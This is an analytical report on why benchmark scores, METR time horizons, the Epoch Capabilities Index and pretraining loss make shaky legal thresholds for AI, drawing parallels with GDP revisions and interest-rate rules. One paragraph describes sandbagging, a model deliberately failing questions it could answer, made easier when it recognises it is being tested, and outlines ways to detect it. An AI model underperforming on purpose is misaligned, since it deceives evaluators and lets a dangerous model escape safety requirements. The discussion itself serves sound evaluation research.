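Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much filtering misses in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They looked for examples that posed the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python, and for 76 percent of the problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces. They ran the filters that several developers had described, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these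 duplicates.

Such duplicates made up about 4 in 10,000 training items. When the researchers added artificial duplicates of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, to training data at that rate, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicate in the training set. A leak can therefore raise scores on questions not counted in k, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. In the team's other training experiments, scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise. The team found no MuSR duplicates in the part of Olmo's real training data that they searched, so the experiment shows only what a leak of this size can do.

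A second method is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. This would have worked in the experiment that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models on data containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 the scores rose sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

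Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got a different result from 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four options, and choosing the right one required a private fact that the model could not work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task was tested with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models, which had at most 344 million parameters, had memorised strings of text, while Singh's had learned facts that they could still use when the wording changed.

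Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested the rewording method on models with and without known leaks. It flagged three quarters of the models trained on the original test questions and none of those trained only on legitimate practice material. It missed all the models trained on the reworded questions, because they had memorised those too. Rewording can also make a test harder. On one benchmark, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions, so an evaluator without a clean model for comparison would have reported leaks in every model.

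Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, at least among older open ones such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. It is less useful to a regulator, because if leaks raise every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same but more models cross a fixed threshold.

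The remaining method is to write new questions, as Zhang and colleagues did. This is slow, and keeping the questions secret protects them only partly. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways an answer can reach a model, and keeping the test private blocks only the leak of the questions themselves. The model may still have trained on the documents the questions came from, learned the outcome of an event the test asks it to predict, or learned the template behind a supposedly new problem. It may also find the answer during the test. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that even tests with restricted access can leak indirectly, for instance through distillation.

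Answers that a model finds during a test at least leave traces in its logs. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* reports 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight. Its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, so this is another case in which a capable model gained little from a leak.

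### Scores that are too low

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator got the model's best work. To attempt a coding task, a model needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions, and a poor scaffold can hide much of the model's ability. Brand and Denain give the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 62.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 70.2 percent with another, so the choice of scaffold would determine whether it crossed a 65 percent threshold. They also cite a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, which scored 33 percent with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6 percent with a different set. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits in February 2026, the scores it measured rose significantly.

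Marking software can fail too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program scored the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions at only about 70 percent. Zhang and colleagues had to raise a default limit on answer length because it cut some models off mid-reasoning.

Readers can't allow for any of this without knowing how much effort the evaluator put into getting good answers. Angulo and colleagues checked 41 evaluation papers and developers' documents and found that 13 percent reported this effort. The figure is rough because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed, but such reporting is clearly uncommon.

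A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 0.70 deliberately fails one in ten of the questions it could answer. It scores 0.63, the same as an equally accurate model that isn't sandbagging on a test with 10 percent faulty questions, and evaluators can't tell the two apart from the score alone. Fresh or reworded questions don't help, because the model can fail those too. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, would make selective failure easier, and Angulo and colleagues treat it as a separate threat to measurement. Evaluators can vary the prompts and tools, or briefly train the model on the task, and treat a sudden jump in its score as a sign of possible sandbagging.

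If a high score brings extra duties, a developer whose model scores just below the threshold may have little reason to look for a scaffold that would raise the score.

### Where scores already carry weight

Benchmark scores mostly play a supporting role in law, as in the EU's Annex XIII and in providers' challenges to the 10^25 presumption. They also enter the law through companies' own safety frameworks, which legislation uses as a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a test score that a company writes into its framework can have legal force.

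METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with frontier AI safety policies. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks and need new protections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built on such levels, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies its requirements only to highly capable models. Under a policy like Microsoft's, a dangerous model could be exempt from the requirements altogether if its score understates its ability.

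Faulty tests have already been part of these decisions. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to follow progress in autonomous coding, which it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and it says evaluation results inform its deployment and safety decisions. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a "hard subset" of SWE-bench Verified among the tests for Anthropic's threshold on automated AI research, and another Anthropic system card includes the same subset among its autonomy tests. If those hard problems overlap with the ones OpenAI audited, many had tests that reject correct fixes, and the scores would understate the ability Anthropic was checking for. Memorised fixes would raise the scores by an unknown amount.

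xAI has gone furthest in tying decisions to particular numbers. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave 15 percent as an example of a threshold on a virology test where specialists averaged 22.1 percent and the best model had scored 35.4. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed that August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, quotes two of its conditions for releasing a model: it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. The post dismisses both thresholds as nearly meaningless. xAI issued a newer version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in June 2026.

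Contamination is more dangerous in an honesty test like MASK than in a test of ability. When questions leak from an ability test, the model looks more capable than it is, and the developer takes unnecessary precautions. But a model that has trained on MASK's questions with honest answers looks more honest than it is, and a developer following the rule would release it.

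## Capability measures that change after publication

MASK and SWE-bench Verified each test one kind of behaviour or skill, so several proposals rely on broader measures of capability. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index combine the results of many tests, and pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. Publishers may later recalculate these figures with new data or a corrected method, which can change a model's score even though the model is the same. Statisticians call such a change a revision, and they call a dataset as it stood on a given date a vintage. If lawmakers attach duties to a fixed value, whether a model has reached that value can depend on the vintage they consult.

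### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that software can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays contractors with about five years' relevant experience to finish as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If METR has no time from a successful attempt at a task, a researcher usually estimates one.

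Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50 percent success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for an 80 percent success rate. The two figures came from the same test runs but differed by a factor of almost 14. If a legislator wrote "a time horizon of eight hours" into a rule without specifying a success rate, it would be unclear whether the rule covered this model.

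### Errors in the time horizon

METR calculates an interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and of the model's attempts, and refitting the curve each time. METR (2026) reports that the interval often extends a factor of two in each direction. The interval for Opus 4.6 was much wider, from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to use in estimating the limit of its ability.

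These intervals leave out errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors bias the strongest models' 50 percent horizons upwards, because the tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated. METR tried to measure the bias by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The result suggested that the leading models' horizons should be about 30 percent lower, but it was consistent with any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

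The shape of the fitted curve can also cause failures on short tasks to raise a model's measured time horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those few failures makes the curve shallower, and for a strong model a shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. If a policy set its limit at ten hours, a developer could take its model out of scope by making it more reliable on short tasks.

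### Two revisions in early 2026

In January 2026, METR published version 1.1 of its time-horizon estimates, using a larger set of tasks. According to a METR progress report (2026), most of the tasks behind the original figures had taken its contractors eight hours or less. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to a little over five hours. The change for Opus 4.5 was tiny compared with its original confidence interval, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The new estimates also made recent progress look about 20 percent faster.

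On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, and so fitted curves that were slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those of earlier models less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

If a law had placed duties on the developer of any model with a 50 percent time horizon of at least 12 hours, Opus 4.6 would have met the threshold on 20 February, when METR added the model to its page, and fallen one minute short of it eleven days later.

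A forecaster would date the crossing from the trend across many models. If horizons double every D months, and a revision lowers all recent estimates by the same proportion, the trend reaches any fixed line later by

delay = D × log2(old estimate / new estimate)

With a doubling time of four months, the March correction amounts to a delay of about five weeks. METR's analysis suggests how far other reasonable changes could move the date:

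| Change to recent estimates | Opus 4.6 before | Opus 4.6 after | Delay in crossing a fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of 3 March | 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min | 1.1 months |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours (15% lower) | 11 h 59 min | 10 h 11 min | 0.9 months |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths (30% lower) | 11 h 59 min | 8 h 23 min | 2.1 months |
| Fitting a different curve (35% lower, the largest cut) | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 47 min | 2.5 months |

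These delays are tolerable for someone planning a year ahead. They matter much more to the developer of the first model near the threshold, whose figure can also change much more than other models' figures. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, most models' time horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were legitimate and that a handful of tasks had a large influence.

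### Running out of hard tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had no figures for some other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and it can't promise to cover every notable release. A law that relied on METR's page would therefore need a rule for models with no figure. If the law set a 24-hour threshold, METR might not be able to tell whether a very capable model had passed it.

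METR returned to the problem that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations and warned in its title that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

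Longer, more open-ended tasks are closer to the work of running a research programme, which is what a rule about automated AI research would address. But software cannot mark them reliably, so the results depend on who judges them and how strictly. Changing the tasks also changes the measure, so a limit that lawmakers chose with the 2025 tasks in mind might be stricter or more lenient on the new ones, even at the same number of hours.

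### How new data changes an old ECI score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. Not every model has taken every test, so Epoch AI can't just average the results. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so that the predicted scores match the observed ones as closely as possible:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

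C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Because Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and test difficulties jointly, results for one model can change the score of another. Suppose a model has taken only one test, on which it scored 60 percent. If the test has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1, the model's capability is 140 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.1, or about 144. Later, several new models do worse on that test than their other results would predict, so Epoch AI refits the index and raises its estimate of the test's difficulty to 143. The first model's score rises to about 147, which would put it over a threshold of 145 even though it was not retested. The score of a model with twenty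 results would change less, because it would also depend on the other nineteen.

New test conditions, such as Epoch AI's February 2026 tool upgrade, can have a similar effect. Older models that Epoch AI doesn't rerun then look weaker by comparison than they are.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast a capability index rises. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures of AI progress but not in a fourth, which it had built from a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been optimising for. An index that gave more weight to tests of this kind would rise more slowly.

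A single trend line for the whole industry can also hide differences between companies. The slope of the leading ECI score roughly doubled in 2024, but nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend did not steepen until late 2025. Rival versions of the index also exist, including one that Anthropic uses internally, so a rule would have to specify which one to use.

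### A trigger at 205 points

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposed on LessWrong that developers promise to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time the index reaches 205. The number comes from a comparison with nuclear accidents. ptd took the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with damage of roughly $3 billion to $6 billion, as the worst AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. The Chernobyl disaster cost about $700 billion. ptd then assumed that danger doubles with every five points, because METR's time horizon used to double with about that much progress on the index.

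That range of damage puts the line between 203 and 208. The assumption that danger doubles every five points matters more. The same method would put the line at about 198 if danger doubled every four points, and at about 212 if it doubled every six. ptd admits that the conversion is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

Epoch AI publishes an interval with each score. The table uses the same bell curve as for compute, but on the index's own scale, to show how a 205-point trigger would perform with 90 percent intervals of three and six points either way:

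| True capability | Chance of a score above 205: interval of ±3 | Interval of ±6 |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 201 | 1% | 14% |
| 203 | 14% | 29% |
| 207 | 86% | 71% |

These errors look acceptable for a commitment that a company needs months to prepare for anyway. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend in Anthropic's version of the index at 29 points a year. At that pace, three points equal about five weeks of progress and six points about eleven.

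ptd's trigger of 205 lies 36 points above GPT-6 Astra, on a part of the scale that nobody has yet calibrated, and an interval for a model at 169 is a poor guide to one at 205. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.1, the formula predicts 98.2 percent for a model at 200 and 98.9 percent for one at 205. If one question in a hundred has a wrong answer key, that error is larger than the 0.7-point difference between the two models. Epoch AI would need much harder benchmarks before it could place a model near the trigger with any confidence, and the results on those benchmarks would revise the scores below it.

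### Pretraining loss as a common limit

Pretraining loss takes longer to reach this ceiling, because text always contains something hard to predict. At each token of a previously unseen text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity, the other common form of the measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.

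*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for making this a shared metric and published OpenAI's own figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has measured every model since GPT-3.5 on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, or 40 percent. At about 0.76, or 47 percent, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

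Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Lower perplexity means a more capable pretrained model, so a developer would breach a perplexity limit by going below it.

Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, including that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Equal reductions in loss may therefore represent very different amounts of progress. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.40, the same reduction removes less than a quarter.

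### The sevenfold acceleration

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to loss against release date for the 13 models in his data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The choice of line matters to anyone setting a limit, because a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

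Some of the break may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the graph may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model's average loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. That rise would hide more than two years of progress at the old rate, and correcting for it would reduce the acceleration from sevenfold to roughly fourfold. Toby Ord also worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he adds that OpenAI admits its set of held-out text is small.

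A real acceleration in loss could still have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model released around March 2026. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. This explanation fits the date of the break well, but it doesn't establish how fast OpenAI will improve once it has used up the backlog.

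Loss departed from its trend, but the ECI and a similar index, the MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a research note of 5 December, offered the hypothesis that the measures diverged because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A regulator watching loss would have seen an emergency in 2026, while one watching the indices would have seen the existing trend continue.

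### Where loss and capability part company

GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses but very different capability scores, and so do GPT-4o and o1. The Rupture Brief reports that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, has the same loss as GPT-4o, about 0.904, but scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

GPT-4.5 is an even harder case for a limit on loss, because it had a lower loss than o3 but was much worse at mathematics and programming. OpenAI built it with a much larger pretraining run, and Mowshowitz observes that its loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. A limit set at GPT-4.5's loss would have blocked that model in February 2025 but allowed o3 and every later OpenAI model up to GPT-5.2, whose loss was still near GPT-4's. Anthropic's improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet also came largely from post-training.

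Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. As Lorica summarises the argument, such a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the pause finding better ways to train. Kaplan warns that relying more on reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous approach.

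Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share both worries. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough that later training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect unused algorithms to accumulate while the limit is in force, which a rival could steal or the developer could apply as soon as the limit is relaxed. They would adopt the limit anyway, because a delay is worth having even if some of the lost progress comes back quickly, and developers could add further restrictions to an existing standard.

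### Why two companies' losses cannot be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company might represent a stronger model than 0.70 at the other. The companies also use different tokenizers. If one divides a file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, two models that predict the file equally well could have losses of 0.80 and 0.89 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the different tokenizers, but not for the different code.

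Each company could still limit itself by its own curve, but a common limit, such as 0.70, would restrict each of them differently. Larsen and colleagues consider this easy to fix, since a third party could prepare one private dataset and test every developer's models on it. The third party would need to keep the dataset out of everyone's training data and rescore older models whenever it replaced the text. Existing losses would then change, and so would the meaning of any limit that developers had agreed to based on the old text.

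A shared dataset would not prevent a developer from deliberately making its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version could pass for ordinary error. If a token appears once in every thousand and the model gives it a probability of one in ten billion, that alone adds 0.023 to the average loss, about as much as OpenAI's models improved in a year before 2026. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to recover any ability the developer had hidden.

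## What GDP revisions did to economic policy rules

Economists have worked with revised figures for much longer than AI researchers have. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a period. Central banks and finance ministries act on GDP figures that statisticians will keep revising for years. European governments have also written GDP into a fixed legal limit, the closest thing in economics to a compute threshold.

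### Why statisticians publish early

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) usually releases its "advance" estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends. Many of the surveys and tax records it needs have not arrived by then, so it fills the gaps by projecting recent trends. A central bank setting interest rates in May has little use for a first-quarter figure that comes out two years later, so BEA publishes early and revises as more data arrive. It releases a second and a third estimate at monthly intervals, an update each September, and an overhaul of the accounts about every five years. According to BEA, each later stage opens a longer stretch of past data to revision.

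*Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compared BEA's early figures for 1999 to 2022 with its latest ones. The advance estimate of annualized, inflation-adjusted GDP growth differed from the latest figure by 1.21 percentage points on average, ignoring direction. Upward and downward revisions cancelled out almost exactly. The third estimate, published two months after the advance one, was hardly more accurate, with an average difference of 1.19 points.

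The revisions had a standard deviation of 1.56 points. If they follow a bell curve, an advance estimate of 2 percent has a 90 percent interval from about −0.6 to 4.6 percent, and when BEA first reports growth of 1 percent, the chance that it will later revise that figure below zero is roughly one in four.

BEA considers its early estimates reliable, partly because the advance and latest figures agreed 97 percent of the time on whether GDP had grown or shrunk. But that check uses nominal growth, which includes inflation and averaged 4.6 percent over the period, so it was seldom close to zero. A rule that depended on whether real output had fallen would be wrong more often.

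Revisions shrink when data arrive sooner. After the Census Bureau began supplying trade figures earlier, the average revision to export growth between the advance and second estimates fell from 1.69 percentage points in 2010–2014 to 0.42 in 2015–2019. But some disagreement remains however much data BEA has. BEA measures the economy both by adding up spending and by adding up incomes, and in principle the two totals should match. In its first release for the third quarter of 2025, BEA reported real growth of 4.3 percent by spending and 2.4 percent by income.

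### News or noise

Whether anyone can improve on a first GDP figure depends on why it later changes. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) sets out a test of the reason. Let p be the first figure, f the final one, and r = f − p the revision.

If the first figure is noisy, then p = f + e, where e is a measurement error unrelated to the final figure. The revision removes the error, so r = −e. High first figures tend to contain positive errors, which means that statisticians will tend to revise them down. A regression of r on p (fitting the straight line that best predicts one from the other) gives a slope of

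−Var(e) / (Var(f) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If growth has a standard deviation of 4 points and the error one of 2, the slope is −4/20, or −0.2. A first figure five points above average should then come down by about one point, and a careful user would make that correction without waiting.

If the revision r is news, then f = p + v, where v is information that nobody had when the first figure came out. The first figure was already the best available forecast, so it can't be used to predict r. The final figure includes v, so it is correlated with r.

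| | Revision regressed on first figure | Revision regressed on final figure | Variation in growth rates after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Negative slope | No slope | Falls |
| News | No slope | Positive slope | Rises |

Mankiw and Shapiro ran the test on US gross national product, then the headline measure, for the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. The results suggested that the revisions reflected news. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones. The last and longest round of revisions had a correlation of 0.44 with the final figures and no statistically significant correlation with any earlier estimates. Interest rates and stock prices didn't predict the revisions either. The one exception was a small revision between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter, which was predictably upward.

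The first figures for the money supply had failed the same test and looked more like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that BEA's staff use judgement to adjust their estimates before release, while the Federal Reserve, which both measures the money supply and tries to control it, may be reluctant to do so.

Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions Are Not Well Behaved*, later found that the first announcements of major US macroeconomic variables were biased, since the average revision was not zero. The revisions were also large compared with the variables themselves and could have been predicted in part from information available at the time. These results don't flatly contradict the earlier ones. Mankiw and Shapiro warned that their small sample might hide some predictability, and Aruoba looked at more than one variable. Fixler and colleagues report an average revision of zero, which is evidence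 against a steady bias in estimates of real GDP growth since 1999, but revisions can average zero and still be predictable.

### Keeping the old figures

Such a test requires the first published figures, which used to be hard to find because statistical offices replaced old tables with new ones. In 1991 Dean Croushore and Tom Stark's research department at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia began to recover them. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes the result, a separate vintage of the main US series for the middle of every quarter since November 1965. The August 1968 vintage, for example, contains the numbers that an economist could have looked up on 15 August of that year.

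Compiling the data took most of a decade. Old publications often printed revised numbers without the date they had become available, and a vintage had to exclude any figure released even a week after its cut-off. Student interns typed in most of the data. Croushore and Stark then looked for errors by checking that the components of output added up to the total and by plotting growth rates to find implausible jumps.

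Revisions changed even five-year average growth rates. Real output grew 2.1 percent a year from the end of 1969 to the end of 1974 in the 1975 vintage of the data, but 2.6 percent in the 1999 vintage. Business investment in the first half of the 1990s grew 5.7 percent a year in the 1995 vintage, but only 2.7 percent in the 1999 vintage. Much of that drop came from a new way of adjusting for prices, which changed the measured value of computers. Croushore and Stark recount in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* that the government revised the whole decade's growth upwards two months after the 1999 vintage.

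Anyone who judges a past decision by today's figures assumes the decision-maker had information that did not yet exist. *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Stark and Croushore, 2002) found that revised data can also make forecasting errors look deceptively small. The Philadelphia Fed still adds to its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* every month, and anyone can download its full history.

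### An interest-rate rule with the figures of the day

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers:

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

R is the rate in percent and π is inflation over the past year. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its potential, the level it could sustain. With inflation at 2 percent and no gap, the formula gives a rate of 4 percent. Taylor noticed that the formula matched the Fed's decisions since 1987 surprisingly well, and it became a popular benchmark for judging whether rates were too high or too low.

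But Taylor had used figures from January 1993 for the whole period. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (1997, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2001), Orphanides calculated what the formula would have given at the time. For each quarter from 1987 to 1992, he took inflation and output from the forecasts Fed staff had prepared by the middle of that quarter. For potential output, he used a series the Fed kept at the time. To check that this series was not driving the result, he also combined it with revised data, and the formula gave nearly the same rates as Taylor's method, apart from a steady difference of about half a point.

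The difference between the rates from real-time data and those from 1994 data had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached almost two points in the worst quarter. Much of it came from the output gap, which averaged −1.25 percent in the real-time data and −0.23 percent in the 1994 data. With inflation at 3 percent, the first gap gives a rate of 4.9 percent and the second gives 5.4 percent.

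Taylor's formula also matched Fed policy less closely on real-time data than on revised data. The standard deviation of the difference between the formula's rate and the actual rate was 0.52 percentage points on revised data and 0.68 on real-time data. The standard deviation of the actual rate's quarterly change was only 0.54 points, so an observer in those years would have predicted the rate better by assuming no change than by applying the formula.

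Data revisions reversed the assessment of Fed policy in 1992. The Fed's rate was below the formula's when calculated with revised data, and commentators explained that the Fed was helping an economy held back by financial troubles. But with the data available at the time, the Fed's rate was above the formula's all year, because the recovery looked much weaker then. The committee that dates US recessions did not announce until December 1992 that the last one had ended in March 1991.

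Waiting for firmer data would have solved little. Over the four quarters after a decision, revisions to the formula's rate for the original quarter had a standard deviation of 0.67 percentage points and were as large as 1.7 points. Estimates of the output gap for that quarter were still changing noticeably between the third and fourth quarters after it.

Orphanides then asked which rule the Fed had been following. When he fitted the formula to its decisions using revised data, the weight on inflation was near Taylor's 1.5. With real-time data it was much lower, and in versions that allowed for the Fed changing rates gradually it was close to zero, as if the Fed had ignored inflation. The weight returned to about 1.5 when he replaced current inflation with the staff's forecasts for three or four quarters ahead. The Fed had probably been reacting to expected inflation, but this was largely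 hidden in the revised data. The estimates are rough because they rest on only six years of data.

The consequences may have been greater in the 1970s, when US inflation rose sharply. Economists had often argued that a Taylor rule would have prevented this by calling for much higher interest rates. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) applied the rule to the figures the Commerce Department published at the time and found that it produced rates similar to the Fed's actual ones. Officials had overestimated how much the economy could produce, so they thought it had slack when it had little. On this account, following the rule would have led to the same mistake, although other economists put more of the blame on policymakers' mistaken ideas about inflation.

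### Why better data would not have saved the output gap

The output gap, the difference between actual and potential output, is small relative to either. If output is 100 and potential output is 101, an error of 1 percent in potential output can erase the gap or double it. Nobody observes potential output, so economists usually estimate it by fitting a trend to past output.

*The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) tested eight methods of estimating trend output on US data from 1966 to 1997. Later revisions to the output gap were about as large as the gap itself. With five of the eight methods, the first estimate had the opposite sign to the final one more than 40 percent of the time, so a policymaker using it to tell a boom from a slump would have done little better than chance. An estimate that was too low in one quarter was usually too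 low in the next, so averaging a few quarters would not have removed the error.

To find the cause, they calculated each gap in three ways. The first used the data available at the time. The second used the final data but stopped at the same quarter, so it differs from the first only because the published figures were revised. The third used the final data for the whole period, so it differs from the second only because it includes later quarters. For most methods, the lack of later data caused more of the problem than the revisions did, though the revisions also mattered.

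A trend is least certain at its end, where it has data on only one side. When output falls for two quarters, the economy may be in a slump that will soon pass, or its long-run growth may have slowed. In early 1975, a straight-line trend showed US output far below potential. Growth stayed slower in later years, which pulled the line down, and the final estimate put early-1975 output at about potential. Perfect output figures in 1975 would not have revealed this. Adding inflation data didn't make the estimates more reliable, because the larger models had more parameters that could be misestimated.

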